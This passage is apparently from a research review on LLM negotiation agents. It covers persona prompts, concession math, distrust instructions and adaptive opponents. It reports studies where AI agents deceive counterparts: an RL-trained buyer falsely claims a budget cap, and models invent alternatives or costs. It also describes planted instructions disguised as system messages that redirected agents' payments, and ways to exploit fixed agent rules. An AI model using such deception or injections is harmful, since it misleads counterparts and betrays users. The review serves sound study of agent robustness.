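Sellers cut their price almost three times as much per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect if sellers make their largest cuts early, because negotiations lasted six rounds on average with angry buyers and nearly 14 with happy ones. The angry buyers almost always left without accepting the lower price.

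Fearful buyers showed a milder form of the same trade-off. When they bought something, they got 17.4% off the retail price, about twice the discount neutral buyers got. But they closed only 3.5% of negotiations, less than a quarter of the neutral buyers' rate.

Luca and colleagues paired each emotion with a behavioral instruction. The one for anger, which tells the agent to resist requests for discounts, seems written for a seller rather than a buyer. But deal rates followed the same pattern in a second version that named the emotion without this instruction, so naming the emotion was enough to stop the agent from buying.

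### When both sides are tough

A tough schedule works best against someone who doesn't have one. Suppose the car buyer opens at $11,500 and has until the deadline to reach the $14,500 limit, while the seller comes down from $15,000 to $12,000. They agree when their offers meet. The concession curve then gives these results:

| Seller's schedule | Buyer's schedule | Price | Time used |
|---|---|---|---|
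| Steady (b = 1) | Steady (b = 1) | $13,250 | 58% |
| Tough (b = 0.2) | Steady (b = 1) | $13,940 | 81% |
| Tough (b = 0.2) | Tough (b = 0.2) | $13,250 | 90% |

The seller gains about $690 if only the seller is tough. If the buyer also becomes tough, the price returns to where it started, and the negotiation takes most of the time available. If it breaks down before they agree, both lose the deal. But neither can safely soften alone, because the other would then gain the $690.

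Models given tough personas often don't reach the late agreement this calculation predicts. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) tested style by having ten GPT-4-turbo personalities divide $100 within six rounds. In games that ended in a deal, the disagreeable agent got $67 from the agreeable one when it made the first offer and $59 when it responded to the first offer. Two disagreeable agents never reached a deal with each other.

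Overall, the personalities that reached agreement most often earned the most. Noh and Chang conclude that agreeableness changes the lowest payoff an agent will accept. Some refusals made no financial sense for any personality. In a second game, with several goods to divide, 130 negotiations reached the last round, where an agent that rejected the final offer got nothing. Agents rejected the offer in about half of those negotiations.

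One uncooperative side can be enough to prevent a deal. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), simulated job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time, and disagreeable candidates never did. So the failures in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment might have happened even with an ordinary counterpart.

But two tough agents can still reach deals. In another part of their study, Deng and colleagues told both sides to be aggressive, patient and completely rational, without revealing the other side's limit. The agents closed about 92% of the negotiations in which a profitable deal existed, at prices near the middle of the zone. Their prompts set the best possible price as the goal, gave a clear limit, and required them to compare each offer with that limit before replying. In such a prompt, "aggressive" seems to describe how to pursue a deal, while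 "very uncooperative" describes someone who may not want one.

Differences between personas can also be harder to see in small models. In *AgreeMate*, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) gave aggressive, fair and passive styles to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Aggressive buyers reached a deal with fair sellers in 85% of negotiations, while passive buyers and passive sellers did so in 64%. With 30 scenarios per pairing, this difference could be due to chance. *AgreeMate* doesn't give a rate for two aggressive agents, which would have been the most useful comparison.

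### Separating the schedule from the tone

A persona prompt usually changes a model's wording, its offers and which offers it accepts all at once, so comparing a tough prompt with a friendly one can't show which change affected the price. To separate these effects, researchers have to take some of the decisions away from the model.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) comes close to testing this, but it used personas as opponents to test a program that buys freight transport. The carriers selling the transport included a "hardliner" that opened at 90% of the allowed range above its cost, conceded very little at first, and walked away after round eight. Some carriers were ordinary software that followed these numbers exactly, and others were language models playing the same character.

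The prompted hardliners agreed more often than the programmed ones and gave the buyer better prices. According to the paper, this happened because the models sometimes ignored the point where they should have walked away. A principal who asks for a hardliner may therefore get a softer negotiator. The opposite happened with the disagreeable GPT-4o agents, probably because their prompts described an unpleasant person rather than a bargaining plan.

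But the freight study changed who controlled the offers and who wrote the messages at the same time. A cleaner experiment would have a program calculate every offer from the concession curve and the model write only the sentence around it. Half of the agents would use b = 1 and half b = 0.2. Independently, half would write warmly and half harshly. The program would also decide when to accept, taking any offer at least as good as its own next one.

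With everything else held constant, comparing the two values of b would measure the effect of the schedule, and comparing warm with harsh messages would measure the effect of tone. In another group, the model would follow the same schedules but decide for itself when to accept. Comparing this group with the rest would show how many deals are lost because of the persona. Every failed negotiation would count as zero, unlike in NegotiationArena's win rates.

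The technology for separating a negotiator's moves from its wording already exists. In 2018, He and colleagues built negotiators that chose a move in one module and wrote the sentence in another. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this design but partly abandon it by giving both jobs to one model. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a related method in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance precisely and vary one at a time. That would be a good way to control tone, but the offers would still need a separate schedule.

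The experiment would also be affordable, because the main test would need about 600 negotiations, fewer than a tenth as many as in the freight study. Detecting a fall in the deal rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 negotiations at each setting, and each negotiation can count toward both the comparison of schedules and the comparison of tones.

This setup would test defense only if some of the counterparts lied, for example by inventing a deadline. An agent on a fixed price schedule would ignore the lie, but it would also ignore a real deadline and lose the sale.

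## Can a model told to be skeptical tell false claims from true ones?

A buyer who says "I have to sign by five o'clock" may be bluffing or telling the truth. Li and Shi's "adversarial stranger" rule calls for suspicion in both cases, but a more useful instruction would make the agent believe real deadlines more often than invented ones.

### When ignoring a claim is right

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and don't have to be true. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the standard result, which goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982), that such talk can be meaningless but can carry information when the two sides' interests are aligned enough.

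When haggling over a single price, a seller mostly can't tell false claims about a buyer's limit from true ones. Suppose some car buyers can pay at most $13,000 and others can pay $14,500. If the seller lowered the price for anyone who said "$13,000 is all I have", both kinds of buyer would say it. The claim doesn't help the seller tell the buyers apart, so the seller should bargain as if nobody had made it.

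Ignoring a claim is different from assuming it is false. An agent that hears "$13,000 is all I have" and concludes that the buyer has more will hold out for a higher price even when the buyer is telling the truth.

Language models sometimes make false claims when they negotiate. Shah and colleagues found that some of their models, o4-mini most of all, falsely claimed to have alternatives to the deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which one model made a false claim about its costs, and recommends that agents check their counterparts' claims.

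Talk is more useful when the parties are bargaining over several things. Suppose the buyer needs the car by Friday and would pay up to $400 for fast delivery, which costs the seller only $100. If the buyer says so and the seller believes it, they can agree on Friday delivery for an extra $250, and each gains $150. A buyer who doesn't need the car by Friday has little reason to make the same claim, because they would pay $250 for fast delivery they don't need.

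Only part of the buyer's message is credible, though. The buyer has a reason to be honest about wanting fast delivery but a reason to understate how much it is worth. A good agent would believe that the buyer wants fast delivery and doubt the value the buyer puts on it. An agent that ignores everything it can't verify would miss the $300 in joint gains.

Even accurate information may not help, since the agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* mostly used theirs to please the other side.

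### Moving the threshold

Suppose an agent believes 90% of the true claims it hears and 60% of the false ones. Its principal then tells it to be distrustful, and it believes 58% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The agent has become more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones, even though the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 38.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, explains why. The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to the agent. True claims seem more plausible than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The agent believes every claim above a certain threshold of plausibility. Raising the threshold makes it reject more claims of both kinds, while better discrimination means less overlap between the two groups.

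Let H be the share of true claims the agent believes, and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The agent's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 before the instruction and 0.20 − (−0.84) = 1.04 afterward, which is almost the same. But c rises from −0.77 to 0.32, so the agent goes from tending to believe claims to tending to doubt them. If it had still believed 90% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, d′ would have roughly doubled to 2.12.

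A higher threshold can still be useful. In this example, the instruction makes the agent reject 40 more of every 100 false claims and 32 more of every 100 true ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the instruction helps when more than 44% of claims are false. If rejecting a true claim is twice as harmful, perhaps because it tends to end the negotiation, more than 62% of claims would have to be false. An agent that was better at telling true claims from false ones would help its principal regardless of how common false claims were.

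To measure d′, an experiment has to include true claims as well as false ones. Many studies of manipulation include only lies, so an agent that believes nothing gets a perfect score.

### How gullible agents are without a warning

Three studies measure how agents treat false claims when they haven't been told to be suspicious. The results show how much improvement is possible, but none of the studies tests whether an instruction to be suspicious would produce it.

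Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran grocery negotiations and had a judge model with access to both sides' limits rate each conversation on two scales from 0 to 4. The honesty scale ran from outright lies to helping the other side against one's own interest. The credulity scale ran from ignoring the counterpart's claims to trusting them fully, with critical evaluation at 2.

When one side knew both limits, it usually misled the other, with honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26. In one example, a rice seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The side that didn't know the other's limit was mildly credulous, scoring 2.25 to 2.69. When neither side knew the other's limit, the Claude and GPT models were more skeptical, scoring 1.44 to 1.89.

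Credulity didn't seem to hurt the agents much, because the uninformed side captured more than half of the surplus. A buyer trained for profit also got better prices than before, even though it became slightly more credulous. An instruction to distrust the other side would have had few losses to prevent in these negotiations. The credulity score also can't measure how well an agent tells false claims from true ones, since it describes how readily the agent accepts claims in general.

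Lies worked better on agents that were choosing where to buy. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented Michelin and James Beard honors, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others planted instructions disguised as system messages.

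Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. Planted instructions often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity.

No restaurant in the test had won the awards it advertised, so an agent that ignores all awards would do as well as one that looks them up. A customer, though, may want an agent that takes real awards into account. Low payments can also have other causes. Qwen3-14B paid manipulative businesses very little because it struggled to pay any business. Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal it received in some of the study's other tests, so it may have resisted false advertising partly because it wasn't comparing businesses.

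The third study, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to negotiation. The researchers had two agents agree on a meeting time for their users. They instructed one agent to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs where it negotiated fairly. They tested six models as the manipulator against three as the target, with 100 runs per pairing and method.

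| Manipulator's method | Got its preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |

In fair negotiations, the same agent got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time. Threats and arguments also got it the slot far more often, but they caused many more breakdowns than lies did. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, which may have added to their breakdowns.

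In the study's other tests, one agent reviewed another's work. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they explicitly mentioned the coercion 80% of the time. They could recognize a threat, but a lie works only if the target doesn't recognize it. Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to resist overt pressure gives little assurance that it will resist deception.

In scheduling, it also usually makes sense to believe the other side. Both users want to meet, and an honest agent has to describe conflicts that its counterpart can't see. An agent that dismissed every such statement would be hard to deceive, but it would have trouble arranging meetings. This may partly explain why deception worked so much better here than in Liu's benchmark, where scripted false deadlines and claims of authority had almost no effect.

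### What a skepticism instruction changes

The best tests of a distrust instruction come from outside bargaining. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions several times and kept those that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, which was right if the model had been wrong and wrong if the model had been right, so conceding was correct only in the first case. Because the users applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases, the researchers could calculate d′ and c.

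Another instruction, much like a careful distrust prompt, told the model to recheck its answer when a claim rested on the user's word, and to change the answer only if the check or some verifiable content supported the change. This mainly changed how readily models conceded. Only one of the seven got better at telling true claims from false ones.

Without the instruction, only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling true claims from false ones. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models became more likely to concede, and four of them became worse at telling true claims from false ones. The citations were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the literature well could in principle have benefited from them.

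A negotiator has a harder job than the models in this experiment, which could work through the question again. A seller's agent can't tell whether a buyer really has another offer just by thinking harder.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models' actions instead of their answers in *Beyond Belief*. They wrote 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords and announcements of schedule changes, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Five models rated how credible a notice was, and then a user asked them to act on it. In some runs, the models received a simple warning about misinformation. The table shows how often they acted with and without the warning. The last column applies the d′ formula to these rates.

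| Model | Acted on false notice | Acted on genuine notice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 1.78 → 1.43 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 1.74 → 1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 1.08 → 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 1.37 → 1.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | – |

The warning made every model act on fewer false notices, and the drop was significant for four of them. But none of the first four became more selective. Their d′ scores all fell, although each drop could be due to chance. Qwen3-14B has no d′ score because the formula gives no finite value for a rate of 100%.

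With the warning, the models' credibility scores separated false notices from genuine ones more clearly, so the failure was in not acting on those scores. Without a warning, models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Reminding Gemma-2-9B of its own rating cut its harmful actions from 83% to 56%, far more than the warning did.

Models can also act against their own reasoning in a negotiation. *Who Should Know What?* reports 11 cases in which a bargaining model accepted an offer while recommending rejection in its written explanation. If an agent does this often, a prompt that improves its judgment of claims may not improve its deals.

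Asking the agent to rate a claim's credibility was also a defense. When Kanaan and colleagues left out that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A principal could therefore have an agent write down how credible a claim is before responding, although the researchers don't compare responses to genuine notices with and without this step in their main results.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern in models' decisions about whether to refuse a request. Changing the system prompt had a larger effect on models' overall tendency to refuse than on their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

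### Warnings for buyers

Two studies tested warnings on buyer agents, which chose among listed products and didn't haggle. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated an online marketplace in which some buyers and sellers colluded to sell bad products. In one condition, they told honest buyers to be cautious and examine a product's details before acting, because "unscrupulous sellers" might have posted it.

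The instruction reduced the bad sellers' success somewhat, but Ren and colleagues plot the effect without giving a number. A warning label on each bad product worked better, and the bad sellers' profits stopped growing once the labels appeared. The comparison favors the labels because the researchers knew which products were bad and labeled all of them correctly, while buyers given only the instruction had to identify the bad products themselves.

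Ren and colleagues counted only purchases from the bad sellers. The cautious buyers may also have bought less from honest sellers, so we can't tell whether the instruction helped them distinguish bad sellers from honest ones or just made them buy less.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its simulated used-car market had twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One fraudster controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When a fraudulent seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the fraudster replaced that seller with a new identity whose reputation was 0.8.

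The researchers protected buyers with a "Skeptical Guardian", which is a prompt combined with a record of the buyer's past purchases, not a separate program that inspects listings. The prompt warns that some sellers misrepresent their cars and tells the buyer to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and its own past purchases. It also gives typical prices for each level of quality, such as $27,500 to $40,000 for a good car and $2,500 to $9,000 for a poor one, and tells the buyer to wait if nothing offers good value.

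When six of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, the prompt cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30% for buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Trading volume stayed about the same, so buyers must have shifted some spending to honest sellers rather than just buying less, as they would if they had become better at telling the two apart. The evidence is limited because there were only three runs per condition and no separate test of each part of the prompt.

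The prompt probably worked because it directed buyers' attention to sellers' reputations. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while fraudulent ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers without the prompt didn't take full advantage of the difference. Such an instruction can't help an agent judge a stranger's claim about a rival offer when the agent has no evidence to check.

Here too, a high detection rate can result from caution alone, because a buyer that passed on every car would never buy from a fraudster. Karten and colleagues trained a smaller model to avoid fraud, and its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. But during training it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

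### Trust based on past behavior

Repeated dealings give an agent another kind of evidence. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects, each with five issues to settle. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent tried to make every negotiation fail while disguising its obstruction as ordinary bargaining.

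After each negotiation, each agent rated its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1, and carried only these scores into the next negotiation. In some conditions, the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. As a control, the researchers gave agents the same explanation but fixed every score at 0.5, so the scores contained no information about who was obstructing.

The table shows how often the agents reached a deal. In the last column, they chose their own criteria for updating the scores.

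| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores fixed at 0.5 | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 31.0% | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 36.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 49.0% | 68.5% |

With fixed scores, agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four settings, though these drops could be due to chance. With updated scores and the same explanation, agreement was higher than with fixed scores in all twelve comparisons, which covered three ways of updating in each setting. These gains are clearer than the drops, particularly for Grok.

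Telling agents to consider how far they trust each other helped only when they had reason to trust some more than others. Distrust prompts also depend on agents having such reasons. But this doesn't test an order to distrust people, because 0.5 is a neutral score and the instructions explained how to use trust in either direction.

The agents used those grounds selectively, accepting the saboteur's proposals in 15% to 28% of votes and honest agents' proposals in 48% to 60%. When agents had the scores but no explanation of how to use them, they usually identified the saboteur, but agreement didn't rise significantly in any setting.

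Some agents correctly expected the saboteur to vote against a deal but wrongly concluded that the deal would fail, so they voted against it themselves. The deal could have passed with the four honest votes.

These results come from groups whose members meet repeatedly. An agent selling one car to a stranger has no record of the buyer's past behavior unless the marketplace supplies a reputation score.

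### Which studies test distrust

| Study | What it tests | Negotiation? | Includes honest claims or offers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basta and colleagues | Distrust instruction | No | Yes |
| Kanaan and colleagues | Distrust instruction | No | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Distrust instruction | No, listed products | Not counted |
| Karten and colleagues | Distrust instruction with evidence | No, listed products | Yes |
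| Sarker and colleagues | Guidance on using trust | Yes, five parties | Yes |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Default credulity | Yes | Not scored separately |
| Bansal and colleagues | Default credulity | Mostly choosing a business | No true versions of the claims |
| Smith and colleagues | Default credulity | Yes, scheduling | No true versions of the claims |

None of these studies tells one side of a price negotiation to be distrustful and then measures how it treats both true and false claims. The closest evidence, from Basta and Kanaan and their colleagues, suggests that a general instruction to be skeptical mostly raises a model's threshold for accepting any claim, true or false.

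### Asking for proof

Many claims in a negotiation come with evidence an agent could check. *Verification Required* (2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk, in which one model sends another a message containing both unverifiable claims and claims that a tool can check. In a typical health insurance claim, for example, the insurer can check some of the evidence but may have no way to check how the hospital describes the patient's need.

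When proof is easy to provide, its absence is also evidence. A car buyer who says that a mechanic found a cracked cylinder head should have the mechanic's report. Honest buyers have a good reason to show it, so the seller can reasonably doubt a buyer who won't. The economist Paul Milgrom analyzed this reasoning in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods.

Models may follow a rule about proof better than a general instruction to be skeptical. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models work as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users without confirmation claimed authority, repeated their demands or cited sources. Five of the models never broke the rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. They only had to check for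 the system message, not judge whether the user seemed honest.

An agent also has to ask for the proof, and models seem to ask few questions. Shah and colleagues found that about 30% of human negotiators' strategies involved listening and probing, compared with under 5% for each of the models they tested. A prompt could correct this by naming the evidence the agent should request for each kind of claim.

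Checking a claim is often cheaper than guessing whether it is true. Suppose buyers who report a cracked cylinder head ask for $1,000 off, and four in ten of them are lying. If the seller believes them all, undeserved discounts cost an average of $400 per claim. Ignoring them all loses sales to the six in ten who are telling the truth. If an independent inspection costs $150, the seller's agent should ask for one.

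## Do the gains survive a counterpart that adapts?

Once a buyer learns that a seller's agent orders an inspection for every reported engine fault, the buyer will stop inventing faults and claim something an inspector can't check, such as a rival offer. Most of the gains from defensive prompts were measured in experiments where the opponent couldn't adapt in this way. In SocialReasoning-Bench, for example, Microsoft used the same opponent throughout, and that opponent never learned how the defended agents behaved.

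### Three degrees of adaptation

A counterpart can switch tactics within a conversation. If a false deadline has no effect, it tries flattery or claims to have little money. It reacts only to messages in the current conversation and uses nothing from it when negotiating with the next agent.

A counterpart can also learn across many conversations. A company whose agent handles thousands of refund requests can record which openings and arguments worked and reuse them. It doesn't need to meet the same principal twice, because many principals will use the same few models with similar prompts.

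A counterpart that knows the prompt can optimize against it. Li and Shi published the full text of their scaffold, so anyone can run a copy of an agent that uses it, try thousands of approaches on it in private, and use only the best one in the real negotiation.

### Exploiting a fixed rule

Suppose a seller's agent grants half of any discount a buyer requests for a defect the agent can't verify. An honest buyer with a $600 repair asks for $600 and gets $300, while a buyer who knows the rule asks for $1,200 and gets $600. If the seller lowers the share to a quarter, the informed buyer asks for $2,400 and still gets $600, so the rule penalizes only honest buyers. A cap on the discount would stop the escalation, but then every informed buyer would claim enough to reach the cap.

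An agent that yields after four refusals has a similar weakness. A counterpart that knows this can refuse four times, whatever the offer, which takes only four short messages. Requiring eight refusals may wear out a human counterpart, but not a software one. If the negotiation lasts only ten rounds, an agent that waits much longer before yielding will lose buyers who really can't pay more.

Accepting any last-round price better than one's limit seems sensible, because it beats no deal, but an opponent can exploit this rule. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an agent that did so in GLEE, a competition in which software agents play economic games against a shared pool of people and other agents. In some negotiations, the agent waited until just before the deadline and then asked for nearly everything. After the researchers stopped changing its code, opponents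 accepted 216 of 246 such demands, and the median deal gave the agent 0.99 of the bargaining zone. The researchers had adopted the tactic only after opponents accepted it ten times out of ten, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Their own agent also accepts any positive surplus in the final round, so an opponent could try something similar on it. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes another GLEE entry, which accepts a profitable offer once the opponent stops improving it. This rule prevents pointless walkaways, but an opponent that discovered it would stop improving its offers early.

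### When stubbornness pays

Knowing a negotiator's rule doesn't always help the counterpart. A buyer can manipulate a seller who follows the rule "grant half of every claim," because the result depends on what the buyer says. The rule "never sell below $14,000" doesn't depend on what the buyer says, so a buyer who learns of it must still pay at least $14,000 or leave.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains how such a rule can be an advantage. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, the most the seller can get is $16,000.

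The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can persuade the third party to cancel it. It also fails if the seller has similarly committed to accept no less than $19,000, because then no sale is possible.

Schelling also suggests using a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. The agent can't rewrite its system prompt during the negotiation, but the counterpart can't read it. Saying "My client won't go below $14,000" doesn't prove that limit, because an agent with a $12,000 limit can say it too. A marketplace could make the commitment credible by publishing a minimum price that its software enforces.

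*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) builds on Schelling's idea with a model in which a bargainer's ability to commit comes from what they would lose by backing down. A language model itself loses nothing by backing down, although a company whose agent concedes may find that the next customer expects the same concession.

Acting stubborn can get a negotiator a better deal even without a binding commitment, as long as the other side thinks the stubbornness might be real. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two bargainers who each have some chance of being truly stubborn, meaning they always demand the same share and never accept less. A bargainer who isn't stubborn can pretend to be. Each then waits for the other to give in, and the delay makes the deal worth less to both.

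Suppose the seller demands a share a of the bargaining zone and the buyer demands b, with a + b greater than 1. If the seller gives in, it gets 1 − b immediately. If the seller's payoff loses value at a rate r per day, waiting costs r(1 − b) per day. If the buyer gives in instead, the seller gains an extra a + b − 1. The seller is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when the buyer gives in at this rate:

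buyer's rate of giving in = r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

If both demands are 0.6 and r is 10% a day, the rate is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 20% a day. Reversing the roles in the same formula gives the seller's rate.

Each day without a concession makes both sides more convinced that the other is truly stubborn. In equilibrium, both must become certain of this at the same moment. The side that starts out less credible would take longer to convince the other, so it makes up the difference by sometimes giving in at the start. If the seller has a 10% chance of being stubborn and the buyer a 1% chance, the buyer gives in immediately with probability 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 90%. The seller expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of the zone.

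The table applies the model to bargainers who are only pretending to be stubborn. The buyer demands 0.6 in every case.

| Seller's demand | Chance seller is stubborn | Chance buyer is stubborn | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the seller's reputation gets it more than half of the zone from a buyer who reasons perfectly. When both sides are equally credible, each expects 0.40, which is worse than an immediate even split. Demanding 0.8 removes the seller's advantage, because the buyer loses less by holding out against such a high demand.

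A hard-bargainer persona should therefore help if counterparts believe that the agent will hold its position. They have some reason to doubt this, since the language models in the freight study sometimes ignored an order to walk away. A counterpart that has negotiated with many copies of a model may know how often it gives in, whatever persona the prompt describes.

Real stubbornness can also hurt both sides. Arnold tested the GLEE agent against 11 kinds of simulated opponent in 400 negotiations each. The agent's median score was negative against only one of them, a hardliner that held one extreme price throughout. That score was −1, the lowest possible, because the two sides seldom had a price they could agree on.

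### Ordinary models adapt little

Language models don't seem to adapt well on their own. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini rarely changed its strategy across scenarios, although o4-mini was very sensitive to context.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from repeated negotiations. They first paired seven prompts, including cunning, desperate, rational and tit-for-tat styles, with one another and found that none was best against every opponent. They then had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate 20 times with a full record of their earlier negotiations. In most pairings, an agent earned about as much in its last five negotiations as in its first five.

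Adding software around the model worked better. Before each move, the agent proposed five strategies. A second model used the record of past negotiations to imitate the opponent, and the agent tested each strategy against this imitation and chose the one with the best result. These agents did improve with experience, without any change to their weights. In the price negotiations, the method helped Claude Sonnet 4 less than it helped Qwen3 and Llama-3.3.

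Evolutionary search can also find tactics a person might not think to write into a prompt. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, changed a buyer's emotion from turn to turn with short instructions such as "You feel angry." They tried many sequences of emotions, kept the ones that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, and combined and altered them to produce new ones. The resulting buyers closed more deals and saved more than buyers with a constant emotion or none. Constant anger stopped nearly all purchases in the study by Luca and colleagues, so being able to change emotion may matter more than which emotion is used.

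Neither study tested these methods against a defensive prompt. But both show that a counterpart can learn across conversations even if the model it runs on adapts poorly.

### Training a buyer on 30,000 negotiations

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a buyer, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B, against a seller that ran on a copy of the same model without this training. The pair negotiated over 802 products from a record of Amazon prices, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds.

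The buyer's reward for a deal was its share of the bargaining zone. The buyer got 0 if the negotiation failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the required format. When no acceptable price existed, any purchase earned a negative reward, so the buyer could also learn when to walk away.

At each training step, the buyer took part in 512 negotiations, and the training method made the behavior behind its better results more likely. After 60 steps, it had taken part in about 30,700. Liu and colleagues divide its development into four phases:

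| Training steps | Opening offers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fell sharply | The buyer got better prices |
| 12–20 | Reached a low point | Negotiations dragged on and more of them failed |
| 20–30 | Rose slightly | The buyer reached more deals |
| 30–60 | Fell again | About 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal |

During the deadlock, the average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations offset the occasional very good deal. The buyer then learned to settle for less. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, because conversations grew longer and the lower openings no longer drove sellers away. The buyer may also have learned which prices this particular seller would accept.

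One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56, called it "my max budget", and captured none of the bargaining zone. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and finally $30, and falsely said it could go no higher. In its private reasoning, the seller treated $30 as the buyer's cap, and it accepted. The buyer captured (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or 0.79 of the zone.

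The seller's prompt already told it to get the highest possible price and keep its cost secret. The seller averaged about 0.6 of the zone against the untrained buyer, counting failed negotiations as zero, but only 0.15 against the trained one. This mild defensive prompt didn't stop the buyer from learning to exploit the seller. There was no version without the secrecy instruction, so we can't tell whether that instruction reduced the seller's losses.

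Other researchers are extending the method. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) develops reinforcement learning for markets where several buyers negotiate at once.

### The same study from the seller's side

Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer by prompting the seller to adopt one of three personas: begging, insulting the buyer, or refusing to yield. The test with the unyielding persona also shows how a tough prompt works as a defense against an opponent that has learned to bargain.

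Each sale splits the whole bargaining zone between buyer and seller, so the seller's average share is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's reward. The table also corrects for the small penalties the trained buyer received for exceeding its budget. For comparison, it includes GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort as a buyer without special training.

| Seller's persona | Deals with trained buyer | Trained buyer's reward | Seller's average share | Deals with GPT-5.4 | Seller's average share |
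|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.766 | 0.15 | 92% | 0.52 |
| Begging | 77% | 0.695 | 0.07 | 89% | 0.51 |
| Insulting | 73% | 0.499 | 0.23 | 64% | 0.41 |
| Unyielding | 40% | 0.117 | 0.27 | 7% | 0.04 |

Against the trained buyer, the seller gained more overall with the unyielding persona, even though it closed fewer than half as many deals. Its share of each sale rose from about 0.17 to 0.68, and it would have broken even with a closing rate of only 23%.

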